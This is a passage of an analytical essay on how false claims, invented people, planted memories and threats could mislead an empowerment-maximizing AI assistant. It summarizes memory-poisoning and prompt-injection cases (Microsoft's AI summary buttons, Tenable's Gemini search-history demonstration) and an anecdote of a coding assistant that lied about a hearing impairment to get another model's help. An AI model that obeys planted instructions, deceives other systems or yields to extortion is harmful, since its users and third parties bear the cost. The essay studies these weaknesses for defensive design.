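Nobody seems to have under-reported rooms or toilets, perhaps because interviewers usually walk through the house, whereas a television is easy to hide. Lying about the television would also have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 for the other items. Banerjee and colleagues call this explanation speculative, though it fits the idea that people lie when lying is easy and worthwhile.

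### A scoring rule that expects manipulation

If some evidence is easier to fake than other evidence, a designer can give it less weight from the start. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this with 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded how people used their phones, and in some weeks it paid them to change a single habit, such as sending more texts. The responses revealed how costly each habit was to fake. In a simplified, one-habit version of their model, a person who normally does x₀ of something will, when a rule rewards it at rate β, do

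x = x₀ + β/c

where c measures how steeply the cost of faking rises. The designer then chooses the weights that predict best *after* everyone has shifted.

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so an ordinary learning algorithm trained to predict income credited 0.625 US cents for each call and deducted 0.395 for each text. Texting was easier to change than calling (c, which measures this difficulty, was 0.035 for texts and 0.591 for calls). The formula therefore predicts that people chasing the reward would send about eleven fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The strategy-robust rule cut the deduction for a text to 0.107 cents and the credit for a call only to 0.542.

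In the final weeks, some participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as high earners, and others could earn money if it classified them as intelligent or active. People who did not know the rule for high earners tended to guess wrongly, making fewer calls and sending more texts, though these estimates are noisy. Once participants could see the rules, the ordinary algorithm's average error rose by 23%. When the robust rule was fully public, its error was only 8% higher than the ordinary rule's error when that rule was secret.

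This is the most direct field test of a defence, but it differs from feigned need in two ways. Participants tried to look better off, not worse off. The researchers also invited them to game the system, so the experiment measured their skill at it rather than their willingness to deceive. People at the 90th percentile of skill found faking 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. If feigned need works the same way, the extra help will go to people who are good at faking, and they probably aren't the ones with the fewest options.

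A helper could copy the method by learning how easy each kind of evidence is to fake, then trusting a bank statement more than a casual remark. But honest people often have only their word, and they would lose help. In Kenya the robust rule was only slightly less accurate when nobody was cheating, with an average error of $3.75 against $3.70, but an average can hide large losses for a few people without papers or witnesses.

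Designers could also retrain the system whenever people adapt, instead of modelling manipulation in advance. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, the ordinary rule's squared error under manipulation was 3,961. Successive rounds of retraining cut it to 626, 8.4 and 4.4, and after a hundred rounds it was 2.1. The robust rule reached 1.9 without retraining, but it needs good estimates of the cost of faking. With estimates about twice the true values, its error was 10.8.

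### When the judge is a machine

People also adjust their behaviour to algorithms that nobody has fully explained to them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs on a music player built for the study. Participants who were told that the system relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. The researchers changed only what participants believed about the algorithm and controlled the actual recommendations. Nearly half of the participants said that they behave strategically on real platforms, and some ignore songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones.

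These listeners wanted better recommendations, so they were more like the human who teaches a goal-inferring assistant than like Ana with her car. The finding still matters for an assistant that measures effective empowerment, because it would infer people's options from their behaviour, which many people already adjust to influence an algorithm.

Job applicants have more to gain from a false impression. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (*AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2025) found that people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them, because they believe that an AI values analytical traits. In one study, the average self-rating on a seven-point scale was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. With a pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment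 but not under human assessment. Nobody had told them the criteria, so secrecy doesn't stop people from tailoring their answers to what they think the assessor values.

When the researchers asked participants to write down why their assumptions about the algorithm might be wrong, the difference from human assessment disappeared. If people believe an assistant helps the helpless, more of them might therefore act helpless, whatever rule it actually follows. This is a guess, because all of these participants were trying to look good. Posing as helpless is less flattering, and pride may hold some people back.

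People may feel less embarrassed in front of a machine. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, July 2026) reports a pilot study and three experiments in which people expressed stronger intentions to behave dishonestly towards an AI service agent than towards a human employee. According to the paper's analysis, this was because they felt less judged by the AI. The effect was strongest when dishonesty was hard to detect and when being moral mattered little to the person's self-image. Priming people to think about being evaluated did not restore the feeling of being judged by the AI.

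*AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar effect, but attributed it instead to people expecting to feel less guilt. The effect was smaller when the machine had humanlike features. The newer experiments measured intentions rather than behavior, so they are stronger evidence that people treat machines and humans differently than of any particular rate of lying.

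People can also have an AI lie for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments with thousands of participants. Scientific American reported that these included a tax game that paid people for misreporting their earnings. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?*, language models were far more likely than humans to follow instructions to lie for somebody else's profit, with a compliance rate of 98%. The models included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026) relays one user's post about a coding assistant that persuaded another company's model to transcribe a video by pretending that its user had a hearing impairment. One anecdote can't establish a rate, but this was a clear case of feigned need, and the user may not have had to think of the lie.

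### Audits

When conscience does little to deter people from feigning need, a designer can raise the penalty for getting caught. McConnell and Millán-Quijano's model of the Georgian households follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which a person weighs the possible gain against the possible punishment, given the odds of each.

By hiding six options, Ana ended up with 15 instead of 12, a gain of three. Suppose that the helper checks one claim in four and that a check always uncovers the truth. If it finds the car, it takes back the three extra options and also imposes a penalty of F options. Lying stops paying when

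¾ × 3 ≤ ¼ × F

so the penalty must be worth at least nine options. For a gain g and a checking rate p, the general formula is g(1 − p)/p. Checking half of all claims would bring the penalty down to three. Checking one in ten would push it up to 27, which is more than Ana has. If the helper let her keep the three extra options, even one check in four would need a penalty of 12.

A penalty of nine leaves Ana with three options. If she values options logarithmically, as the assistant's formula does, such a loss frightens her more than the simple sum suggests, and a penalty of about six is enough. (It solves ¾ log₂ 15 + ¼ log₂(12 − F) = log₂ 12.)

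The assistant would have difficulty carrying out the threat. Cutting Ana from 12 options to three while Ben keeps 12 lowers aggregate power at ξ = 1 from 2.58 bits to 1.26. Her successful lie would have lowered it by only 0.09 bits, so by the assistant's own measure the punishment does about fourteen times as much harm as the offence. Ana also becomes the person with the least power, so the rule would send help to her first. An assistant that considers only Ana and Ben would threaten and then forgive, and the neighbours would eventually notice. It could justify punishing her only by the lies this would deter, which its human model would have to predict. Alternatively, its designers could fix the penalty in advance or leave it to a human institution.

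Checks can also punish honest people. If 25 of a hundred honest neighbours are checked and one check in twenty wrongly finds guilt, one or two of them lose nine options despite being honest. Even flawless checks take time and reduce privacy. Suppose they use up hours in which the helper could have added two options. Ana tells the truth and both neighbours end up with 11 options, but aggregate power is 2.46 bits, slightly less than the 2.49 bits when the helper checks nothing and Ana lies. At ξ = 2 the order reverses, with 5.92 bits for checking and 5.90 for the lie. Ben would surely prefer the checks, which leave him with 11 options instead of nine.

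### Ordeals and begging chicks

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser described a way to identify people in need without checking what they own. The idea is to attach an *ordeal* to the help, such as a queue, a tedious form or a trip to an office, that only people who badly need the help will put up with. Björkegren and colleagues regard this as a special case of their method, since the official learns about need from what people are willing to bear. Researchers have run field trials of ordeals in Indonesia and Kenya.

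Biologists reached much the same idea by studying nestlings. A parent bird can't see exactly how hungry each chick is, and every chick wants more than its share. H. C. J. Godfray showed in 1991 that begging can still be honest if it does the chick some harm. A hungry chick gains more from the next worm, so it has more reason to beg hard, and the parent can safely feed the loudest.

John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan poet who, wounded on a battlefield, is supposed to have given his water to another soldier. In a simple version, one player holds the water and the other may or may not be very thirsty. The water is worth a to a thirsty player and a smaller amount b to a comfortable one. Asking for it costs c. Between strangers, only the thirsty will ask if

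b < c < a

If the players are relatives, the asker also cares about the holder's loss d, in proportion to their relatedness r, so the asker weighs c + rd instead of c alone. Concern for the holder therefore allows a smaller c, and if rd alone lies between b and a, asking can be honest even when c is zero. By analogy, a small inconvenience may be enough to keep neighbours who care about Ben honest, while strangers in a large city would need a bigger one.

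In this game, the burden of signaling falls on the wrong player. The thirsty player bears it every time, while the comfortable one avoids it by staying silent. Audits at least direct the penalty at people who lie about their need.

The example of the neighbours can show how much an ordeal could take from Ben, though none of the studies does this calculation. Ana has eight options, Ben has four and the helper has twelve to give. The helper now divides its twelve options equally among those who complete an ordeal, which takes the same share of everyone's options, as a lost afternoon might. If Ana took part, she would rise from eight options to 14, so the ordeal must take three-sevenths of her options to leave her no better off than if she had stayed at home. Ben, applying alone, rises to 16, loses three-sevenths and ends up with about nine, hardly more than he had when Ana lied.

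An ordeal can also deter people who really need help. A long queue is hardest on people with bad knees, and a tedious form is hardest on people who are easily confused. Paperwork is a particularly doubtful ordeal now that many people can hand a form to an AI agent, because the burden would fall mainly on those without a good one.

### Help that ignores apparent need

People gain nothing by feigning need if the helper gives everyone the same amount of help. If Ana and Ben each get six options, Ana ends up with 14 and Ben with 10, whatever either of them says about cars. Ben would do better under honest targeting, which would bring him to 12, but worse under targeting when Ana hides six options, which leaves him with nine. Equal help is better for him than targeting whenever Ana would hide more than four options, because she starts with four more than he does and would then look worse off than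 him.

| Arrangement | Ana's options | Ben's options | P at ξ = 1 | P at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help by need, both honest | 12 | 12 | 2.58 | 6.17 |
| Help by need, Ana hides 6 | 15 | 9 | 2.49 | 5.90 |
| Checks deter Ana but use up 2 options | 11 | 11 | 2.46 | 5.92 |
| A check catches Ana, penalty of 9 | 3 | 12 | 1.26 | 3.08 |
| An ordeal deters Ana | 8 | 9.1 | 2.09 | 5.18 |
| Equal help for everyone | 14 | 10 | 2.54 | 6.05 |

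Every deterrent in the table except the penalty leaves honest Ben with fewer options than honest targeting would. The penalty takes options from Ana instead. Equal help comes closest to the ideal, but only because the gap between the neighbours' options is fairly small. If Ana had thirty options, honest targeting would give all twelve new options to Ben, and she would have to hide more than 14 of hers to get any. Equal help would waste six of the new options on her, though she hardly needs them. An assistant that maximizes aggregate power would not choose equal help on its own, since it has evidence that Ben has less. Its designers would have to forbid it to use that evidence, which would remove much of the protection for the weakest.

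Instead of checking claims, a helper can deter some false ones by offering help that is useful only to people in real need. A lift into town adds nothing for someone who could secretly drive there. In the earlier examples, Ana gained by hiding her car because the helper's options were all new to her. If she says she has no car and the helper offers only lifts, she gains nothing by lying, and nobody has to check whether she has one. But this restriction also limits what Ben can get. He might have benefited more from physiotherapy, or from money, which he could spend on things the helper hasn't thought of, but someone with a hidden car would ask for money too.

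## Can others distort the assistant's picture of the people it serves?

Ben can be honest and still lose help, because other people can mislead the assistant about him. An assistant that maximizes empowerment computes each person's power from its human model, much of which comes from records, other people's remarks and general assumptions. Someone who hides their own options, as Ana did, corrupts only a small part of that model.

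Heitzig and Potham's assistant has to know who the people are, what each of them can do, which goals they might have, and how they choose. In their example of a behaviour model, a person follows a habit with probability ν and otherwise weighs their options, more or less accurately depending on β. The person also acts on beliefs about what other people will do, and those beliefs may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham work out what the assistant does when its model of the people is right. The calculations below put false values into the same formulas, which their papers do not do.

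### Invented people

Aggregate power depends on the sum of 2^(−ξI) over everyone the assistant counts as a person. At ξ = 1, a real person with 4 bits of power, equivalent to sixteen sure options, adds 1/16 to this sum, while someone with 0 bits adds 1. One invented person with no power therefore weighs as much as sixteen real people with 4 bits each, and giving the invented person one bit raises aggregate power as much as giving one bit to each of the sixteen. At ξ = 2, the invented person would weigh as much as 256 real people with 4 bits each.

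Help meant for an invented person goes to whoever invented them. In the neighbours example, Ana has eight options, Ben has four and the helper has twelve to hand out. Ana now invents a lodger who never leaves the house and has only one option, which is 0 bits. The helper brings all three to about 8.3 options, and Ana keeps the options it hands out for the lodger. She ends up with 15.7, slightly more than she got by hiding six of her own, and she has told the truth about herself. She can also invent more lodgers, whereas she could never hide more options than she had.

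| Lodgers Ana invents | Help by need: Ana | Help by need: Ben | Equal help: Ana | Equal help: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 18 | 6 |

With four lodgers, Ben gets nothing from an assistant that allocates help by need. Dividing help equally, which made it pointless to fake need, works a little better, but each extra name still brings an advantage.

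Ana could also get all twelve options by convincing the helper that Ben had moved away. The helper would then treat Ben as a bystander, so the result that protects a person's last bit of power would no longer apply to him.

An invented person can do damage even if nobody collects the help. Suppose the sixteen people with 4 bits are real, and the assistant can either give each of them another bit or do nothing. A softly maximizing assistant with β_r = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation, prefers the useful action by 32 to 1 (looking one step ahead, with η = ρ = 1). If the assistant's model also includes one invented person whom no action can help, the odds fall to about 4 to 1, because the score now depends heavily on someone who never improves. With ten invented people they are about 5 to 4, so the assistant does nothing for the real people almost half the time. A full maximizer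 would not have this problem, because the ranking of the two actions stays the same. Soft maximization protects against some errors in the model, but here it makes the false entries harmful.

The closest evidence on whether AI systems would accept an invented person comes from a test with an invented company. According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones*, the marketing agency Fractl added the company to simulated search results alongside five real competitors. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. A person is probably harder to check than a company, since most people have little public record and many prefer it that way.

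### False records of options and goals

Ana could also leave the number of people alone and exaggerate what Ben can do. Suppose she mentions that he has savings and a cousin with a van, and the helper wrongly counts six extra options for him. It now sees eight options for Ana and ten for Ben, and aims for 15 each. Ana gets seven more, for a true total of 15, and Ben gets five more, for a true total of nine. The result is the same as when Ana hid six of her own options, because the helper's split depends only on the gap it sees between the two neighbours, which is the same in both cases.

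Exaggerating people's power is harder to spot than hiding a car, because it sounds like a compliment. It can also happen without malice. A bus timetable that still lists a cancelled route makes everyone on that route look more powerful than they are, and the bus company has little reason to correct it quickly.

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, so that the assistant needs no data about any individual's goals. Nobody could then shrink Ben's list by tampering with his file, but anyone who publishes enough text about their products might influence the list for everyone.

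Suppose a person can attain two goals, and the assistant can open a path either to a library or to a shopping centre. The list has one goal for the library but eight for the shopping centre, one for each shop, because of the centre's advertising. The person could then attain three goals with the path to the library, or ten with the path to the shopping centre. At β_r = 1, the assistant is 3.3 times as likely to choose the shopping centre, and at β_r = 3 it is 37 times as likely. This is the sandwich problem from the first section, but here a company profits from it.

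False information about habits may be the most dangerous kind, because it makes taking options away look harmless. Suppose a tenant has eight doors and chooses perfectly whenever they think about it, and so has 3 bits. A landlord who wants to lock seven of the doors convinces the assistant that the tenant uses the eighth out of habit nine times in ten. The model then gives the usual door a chance of 1 and every other door a chance of 0.1. At ζ = 2 the sum is 1 + 7 × 0.1² = 1.07, which makes about 0.1 bits. The assistant therefore calculates that locking the seven doors would lose the tenant only 0.1 bits, when the real loss is 3.

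### How well a person chooses

The menu formula from the first section, (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), is Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 7. Under this formula, a person with β = ln 11 (about 2.4) should get ten options at ζ = 2. In a simple choice between two things, this person picks the wrong one about once in twelve tries. If somebody makes them appear to err once in five tries, the estimate of β drops to ln 4 (about 1.4) and the menu shrinks to three options.

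The person's real power falls from 1.6 bits to 1.1, a fairly modest loss. They also choose more accurately, getting what they want 85% of the time when it is on the menu, up from 55%. But seven of the ten things they might have wanted are gone, and the formula doesn't determine which three should stay, because all ten have equal value in it. A seller who can influence that choice gains a great deal from the shorter menu, because they face two competitors instead of nine.

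Overestimating a person's competence can be worse than underestimating it. If the assistant takes someone whose β is ln 4 to have a β of ln 11, it offers ten options, and the person gets the one they intended only 31% of the time. With three options, they would get it 67% of the time. Companies that sell complicated products might want the assistant to overestimate their customers in this way.

Proposition 8 is about confirmation. The assistant commits to acting on an order once the person has given it and then confirmed it k − 1 times. Any inconsistent answer sends them back to the beginning. With an error rate ε and a discount factor γ, the best k is the one that maximizes

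γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, the values for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.891, 0.964 and 0.958, so k is 2. Since k includes the order itself, the person confirms once. If someone makes the error rate look like 32%, the values for k = 2, 3 and 4 are 0.790, 0.832 and 0.806, so the person has to confirm twice. (The paper's shorthand, ln(1 − γ)/ln ε, would suggest three times, but it holds only when γ is very close to 1.)

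By the formula, k = 2 and k = 3 are equally good at an error rate of about 13%, so an outsider needs to add only a few mistakes to the record, rather than push the rate to 32%. The harm is mostly delay. A person who really errs 10% of the time has to give about 4.1 answers per order instead of 2.4, while the risk that the assistant carries out the wrong order falls from 1.2% to 0.14%. The delay matters little for groceries, but it could matter when someone needs to stop a payment quickly.

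Again, making someone look more competent does more harm. If a person who errs 32% of the time appears to err 10% of the time, they confirm once instead of twice, and the chance of a wrong order going through doubles from 9% to 18%. Heitzig and Potham note that the number of confirmations can eventually fall as the error rate rises, because people increasingly fail to confirm orders they meant to give. At an apparent error rate of 50%, which is pure guessing, the best k is 1 and the assistant obeys immediately. An outsider who wanted a careless order to go through unchecked could therefore try to make the person appear to be guessing.

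Outsiders can even make someone actually choose worse, for example by repeatedly interrupting them. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating β from observations, citing a study that classified mental workload from brain recordings. The interrupted person would correctly be estimated to choose badly.

### Predictions that change behaviour

An assistant might discover some of these errors by watching what people do next, but their behaviour partly depends on what the assistant has already assumed about them. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, a model with parameters θ learns from one set of data, but using it changes the data distribution to D(θ), for which θ is probably no longer the best choice. For example, when a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it.

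The shift can expose an error or hide it, and Heitzig and Potham's two propositions differ on this. Confirmation exposes it, because a person who errs 10% of the time contradicts their own order in 18% of cases when asked to confirm it, while one who errs 32% of the time does so in 44%. After a few dozen orders, the assistant could tell the two apart without knowing what either person wanted, so it should soon reject a planted false claim about someone's error rate if it keeps checking.

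A short menu offers no such check. When someone picks the second of three options, only they know whether they meant to. The assistant could learn how accurately they choose if it knew their goal, but a goal-agnostic assistant has no beliefs about their goal. The records would also come to support the mistake, because a person who sees only three options can't choose the other seven. Their history then looks repetitive, and an assistant that infers habits from history will raise its estimate of ν, which makes the missing options seem even less valuable. The person may also get worse at choosing for lack of practice, which would make the original lie true.

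Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that world models used for decisions will sometimes have to make performative predictions. They suggest counterfactual queries as a possible remedy, which roughly means asking a model what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. This could show how someone would choose from a full menu if the assistant had never shortened it. But the model needs good evidence about that case, which becomes scarcer the longer the short menu lasts. An easier safeguard would be to show everyone a full menu now and then, though some people will find it overwhelming.

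### Planted memories

All of this assumes that outsiders can get false claims into an assistant's model of a person. Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, and companies have already tried to add to those notes.

Microsoft (2026) found buttons on company websites that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. Over 60 days, in links from email traffic, Microsoft's researchers counted 50 different requests like this from 31 real businesses, in fields including health, finance, law and security. If the request worked, the assistant would afterwards treat what it had remembered about the company as the user's own preference.

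Microsoft does not estimate how many of these attempts succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. Still, the number of attempts shows that ordinary companies will try this when it is easy. Ready-made tools for it were publicly available and marketed as a way to get noticed by AI.

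*The Trifecta* (2025), a report by the security company Tenable, describes how a website could give an assistant false information about a user's behaviour by adding searches to the user's Google history. Google's Gemini, which used this history to personalize its answers, treated the added searches as the user's own and followed instructions hidden in them. In the demonstration, this could expose personal information Gemini had saved. Google withdrew the vulnerable model after Tenable reported the problem, and Tenable doesn't report any real victims.

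*Hidden in Memory* studies an even more relevant attack, in which someone manipulates a document or web page so that an assistant reading it stores a made-up memory about its user. The memory can lie dormant and then affect several later conversations.

The frequency of such attacks is hard to estimate. Google searched a large public archive of web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems and found mostly pranks, promotion and amateur experiments. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but were still unsophisticated. The archive leaves out most social media. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers. People seem more willing to plant instructions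 that benefit themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study of 196,682 CVs in which about 1% contained hidden instructions, presumably written by the applicants.

None of these cases involved an assistant that maximizes empowerment, and the planted notes that Microsoft found were about which company to trust, not what the user could do. But a note saying that a user gets confused by long lists could be planted the same way. Under the formula above, such a note could lead the assistant to cut ten options to three, and a second note naming a trusted company could influence which three it keeps. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would therefore give the companies in Microsoft's study, which already wanted to be on the shortlist, a reason to want a shorter list too.

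### Proof that a person exists

The obvious defence against invented lodgers is to check that each name belongs to one real person, for example with an official document, a fingerprint or a visit. People call this *proof of personhood*. Heitzig and Potham's formula can't make this check. One of their axioms requires aggregate power to depend only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are, so a false name counts as much as a real one. They expect the question of who counts as human to arise in very large settings, but don't propose an answer.

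A personhood check that burdens everyone equally does not help. Ana gains 3.7 options from her first lodger, so registering a name would have to use up at least that much to deter her. But the total is fixed at 24, so Ben loses exactly what Ana gains. If registration takes 3.7 options from him, he ends up with 8.3, the same as if Ana had invented the lodger. The check is even worse in a larger group, because one false name takes very little from each honest person, while registration takes the full amount from each of them. So a check is worthwhile only if it is much easier for a real person to pass than for someone faking one. A face-to-face visit meets this condition, because Ben can appear as himself, while Ana would have to hire someone to pose as each lodger.

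Wrongly rejecting a real person is at least as serious as accepting an invented one. If the check rejects Ben, all twelve options go to Ana, as they did when she invented four lodgers. People without documents or a fixed address are probably the most likely to fail the check, and the formula is supposed to help them first.

A designer could reduce this problem by weighting each person by the probability that they are real. But if the assistant thinks there is a one in ten chance that a lodger with 0 bits exists, that lodger still gets as much weight as 1.6 real people with 4 bits. Ana could offset the lower weight by inventing ten times as many lodgers.

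Economists and computer scientists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Neither kind of help in the table has this property. A fixed amount for each address would come closer, since it wouldn't depend on how many lodgers Ana reports, but it would give large families too little. Help that someone must use in person would also prevent this kind of abuse in many cases. If the helper offers the lodger only lifts, nobody gets into the car, and after a few wasted trips the helper has good evidence that there is no lodger. But Ana could still abuse offers of money or anything else that she can collect for someone else.

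Ignoring need altogether would reduce the incentive but not remove it. If the assistant helped everyone equally, Ana's first lodger would still bring her two extra options, compared with 3.7 when help is based on need. Honest people with few options would also lose the priority that the formula is meant to give them.

### Where a claim came from

Besides false names, an assistant may have false records about real people. It could record where each piece of information about a person came from. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, who runs a company that sells memory software for AI agents, recommends tracing a planted memory to its source to contain the damage, though he says it is much better to catch such memories before the assistant stores them. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his advice fits the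 cases above. If Ana's remarks turn out to be false, a helper that recorded its sources can remove everything based on what she said.

A record of origin has to show whether the user typed the words or a website supplied them. A simple "from the user" label would have missed the attacks in both Tenable's demonstration and Microsoft's cases. In the first, the false searches sat in the user's own history. In the second, the request arrived through the user's own assistant after the user had clicked.

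Even a perfect record of who said what doesn't show whether Ana's remark about Ben's savings is true. The helper would also have to consider who benefits from the claim. It could discount what rivals for the same help say about each other, especially when they say the other is better off, and it could tell Ben what it believes about him and let him correct it. Ben then has his own reason to understate what he has, so the problem of feigned need returns, but he could at least dispute specific claims, such as that he has a cousin with a van.

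Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system fail. This testing would have to cover the behaviour model, where their 2025 paper names the habits and the rationality parameter β as particular concerns. Apart from manipulation of the list of goals, the faults they describe come from inside the project. A red team would also have to play the parties outside it: the neighbour, the landlord and the company with a button on its website.

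The team would need to watch for a long time. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on AI agents with memory. Some of the attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction, and tests that examined one step at a time could miss them. A false note about someone's competence might also do its harm slowly, as the assistant offers the person fewer options and their history becomes less varied.

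Testing the behaviour model also requires knowing what people wanted, which the assistant is designed not to know. Researchers could ask volunteers to write down their goal before each task, keep the answers from the assistant, and put a false note in some volunteers' files. Comparing how often the two groups achieved their written goals would show how much harm the note did, and repeating the comparison after a few weeks would show whether the assistant had detected the false note.

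## What can rival agents gain by threats or by assistants of their own?

Unlike a false record, a threat can work even when the assistant's beliefs about everyone are correct, because it changes what will happen if the assistant refuses. An assistant that maximizes empowerment values every option its user has, so a rival can put pressure on it by threatening any of them.

### A road worth two bits

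This example is invented, but the measures it uses come from the literature. Ana now has an assistant that serves only her. On market day she can drive to any of four towns, take the van or the car, and run her stall in the morning or the afternoon. That makes sixteen possibilities, or 4 bits. The road to three of the towns crosses land owned by a neighbour, Carl. If he closes it, she has four possibilities left, or 2 bits. Carl says he will close it unless the assistant gives him the van. Giving him the van would leave her with eight possibilities, or 3 bits.

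The assistant gives Carl the van, because 3 bits are better than 2. Carl doesn't need to know anything about what Ana wants. If she has gone to the same nearby town every week for years, she has lost a van to protect a road she never uses. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would be harder to pressure this way, because Ana's habits mean the three distant towns add nothing to that measure.

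Suppose Carl closes the road with probability q if the assistant refuses and with probability r if it pays. If T is the threatened loss in bits and c is the price, paying is better on average when

(q − r) × T > c

If T = 2, c = 1, and Carl keeps his word after payment (r = 0), the assistant pays when it thinks he is more than 50% likely to carry out the threat.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would pay sooner, because its long-term score penalizes uncertainty. For one user, looking one step ahead, their formulas give the condition

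q > (2^(κc) − 1) / (2^(κT) − 1)

where κ is the product of their parameters ξ, η and ρ. At κ = 1 the assistant pays if q is above one third, and at κ = 2 if it is above one fifth. Higher values of these parameters are meant to protect people from sudden losses, but they also let Carl succeed with a less believable threat.

If the assistant serves Carl as well as Ana, it gives in even more easily. Suppose he also has 4 bits and the van would give him a fifth. The assistant weighs his gain against her loss, and at ξ = η = ρ = 1 it gives in if q is above one sixth. Rivals also have a reason to threaten whoever has least, since aggregate power gives that person's losses the most weight. At ξ = 2, the assistant would take a bit from each of fifteen people who have 3 to protect one person's last bit.

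Closing the road costs Carl k, the van is worth G to him, and the assistant gives in to his threat with probability a. If he always closes the road when the assistant refuses, threatening is worthwhile when a × G > (1 − a) × k. A softly maximizing assistant refuses some of the time, but not often enough to deter him. At β_r = 1 it gives in two times out of three, so threatening is worthwhile if the van is worth more than half of what closing the road costs him. At β_r = 5, it gives in 97% of the time.

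### Why paying invites more threats

Carl can still close the road after he has the van, so he next demands Ana's morning pitch. Refusing would leave her with 1 bit and giving in leaves her with 2, so the assistant gives in. She now has as much as she would have had if the assistant had refused the first demand and Carl had closed the road. He then demands that she stay away from two of the towns. Refusing would leave her with nothing to choose from, so the assistant gives in again, and she is down to 1 bit. Each concession was the better choice when the assistant made it, but together they took more from her than closing the road at the start would have.

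An assistant that looks ahead can do better. If each payment leads to another demand with probability p, the expected number of demands is 1/(1 − p), and paying is better on average only when

q × T > c / (1 − p)

In the example, with q = 1, the assistant should refuse if it expects another demand more than half the time. Heitzig and Potham's human model can account for further demands once people have seen the assistant pay, but it does not cover a rival who has never dealt with the assistant and has worked out from its objective that it will pay.

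### Who can make a believable threat?

Once the assistant has refused, closing the road only costs Carl money, unless he wants a reputation for doing what he says. People who make threats therefore look for ways to commit themselves to carrying them out. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that AI agents could make this possible, because an agent can carry out a threat without giving its owner a chance to back down. One of their examples is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. They also point out that ransomware works better when the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data. Such a promise lowers r in the condition above.

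Little is known about extortion between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues report no measured case of it, and their discussion of coercion is mostly a forecast based on older theory and known ways of attacking AI systems. They expect threats against people, for example to reveal private information gathered by AI surveillance, and threats against AI systems that act for people, for example to hack one and limit its resources. They say that if AI gets better at attack without defence improving to match, extortion could require fewer resources and become more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect.

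### Promising in advance

A long-standing reply to threats is a public promise never to give in. The closest result in the empowerment literature is Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 9, which is why their assistant would commit openly to its own policy. The proof compares the same game with and without that commitment. The assistant behaves identically in both, so any plan the person could use without the commitment works just as well with it. No goal becomes less attainable, so the person's long-term power doesn't fall.

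The proposition assumes a single, perfectly rational person with no rival, and an assistant that maximizes fully. More importantly, the assistant promises only what it would do anyway. If it would give Carl the van, it announces that policy, which is what Carl wants to hear.

To deter Carl with a promise, the assistant has to commit to something it would rather not do when the time comes. If it commits to refusing to pay and Carl believes it, he gains nothing by threatening, and Ana keeps her 4 bits. If he threatens and closes the road regardless, she has 2. Paying him once would leave her with 3. So the promise is better on average if fewer than half of the people in Carl's position would carry out the threat despite it. Heitzig and Potham's framework allows this calculation because it treats different histories of promises as different states of the world, and the human model can predict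 different behaviour in each. But they do not prove that their assistant would make such a promise.

Promises can also go wrong. Hammond and colleagues describe a possible "commitment race", in which each side tries to bind itself first and the two sides make incompatible promises. If Carl's agent has already bound itself to close the road when Ana's assistant binds itself to refuse, the road closes and both sides lose. An assistant may also mistake a warning for a threat. If Carl says that the road will close unless Ana pays for repairs, refusing on principle is a poor response. A person could be allowed to correct such mistakes, but Carl would then have less reason to believe the assistant's promise.

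Hammond and colleagues prefer methods that help honest agents more than extortionists, such as giving each AI agent a unique identifier so that it can build a reputation. A rival could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept a loss each time it did so and escape punishment afterwards.

### Making threats harmless

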